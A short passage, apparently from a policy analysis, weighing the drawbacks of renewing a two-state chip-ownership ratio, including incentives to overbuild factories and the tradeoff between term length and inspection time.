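The main drawback is that the two states would argue over the ratio again at each renewal. If negotiators base the next ratio on chip production, both states have a reason to build more factories before the talks, even if they can't yet use the chips. With a one-year term, a quota on ownership would also leave little time for verification, because inspectors might spend much of the year just counting what each side had declared. Terms of two or three years would give inspectors more time but make the error in the ratio larger.
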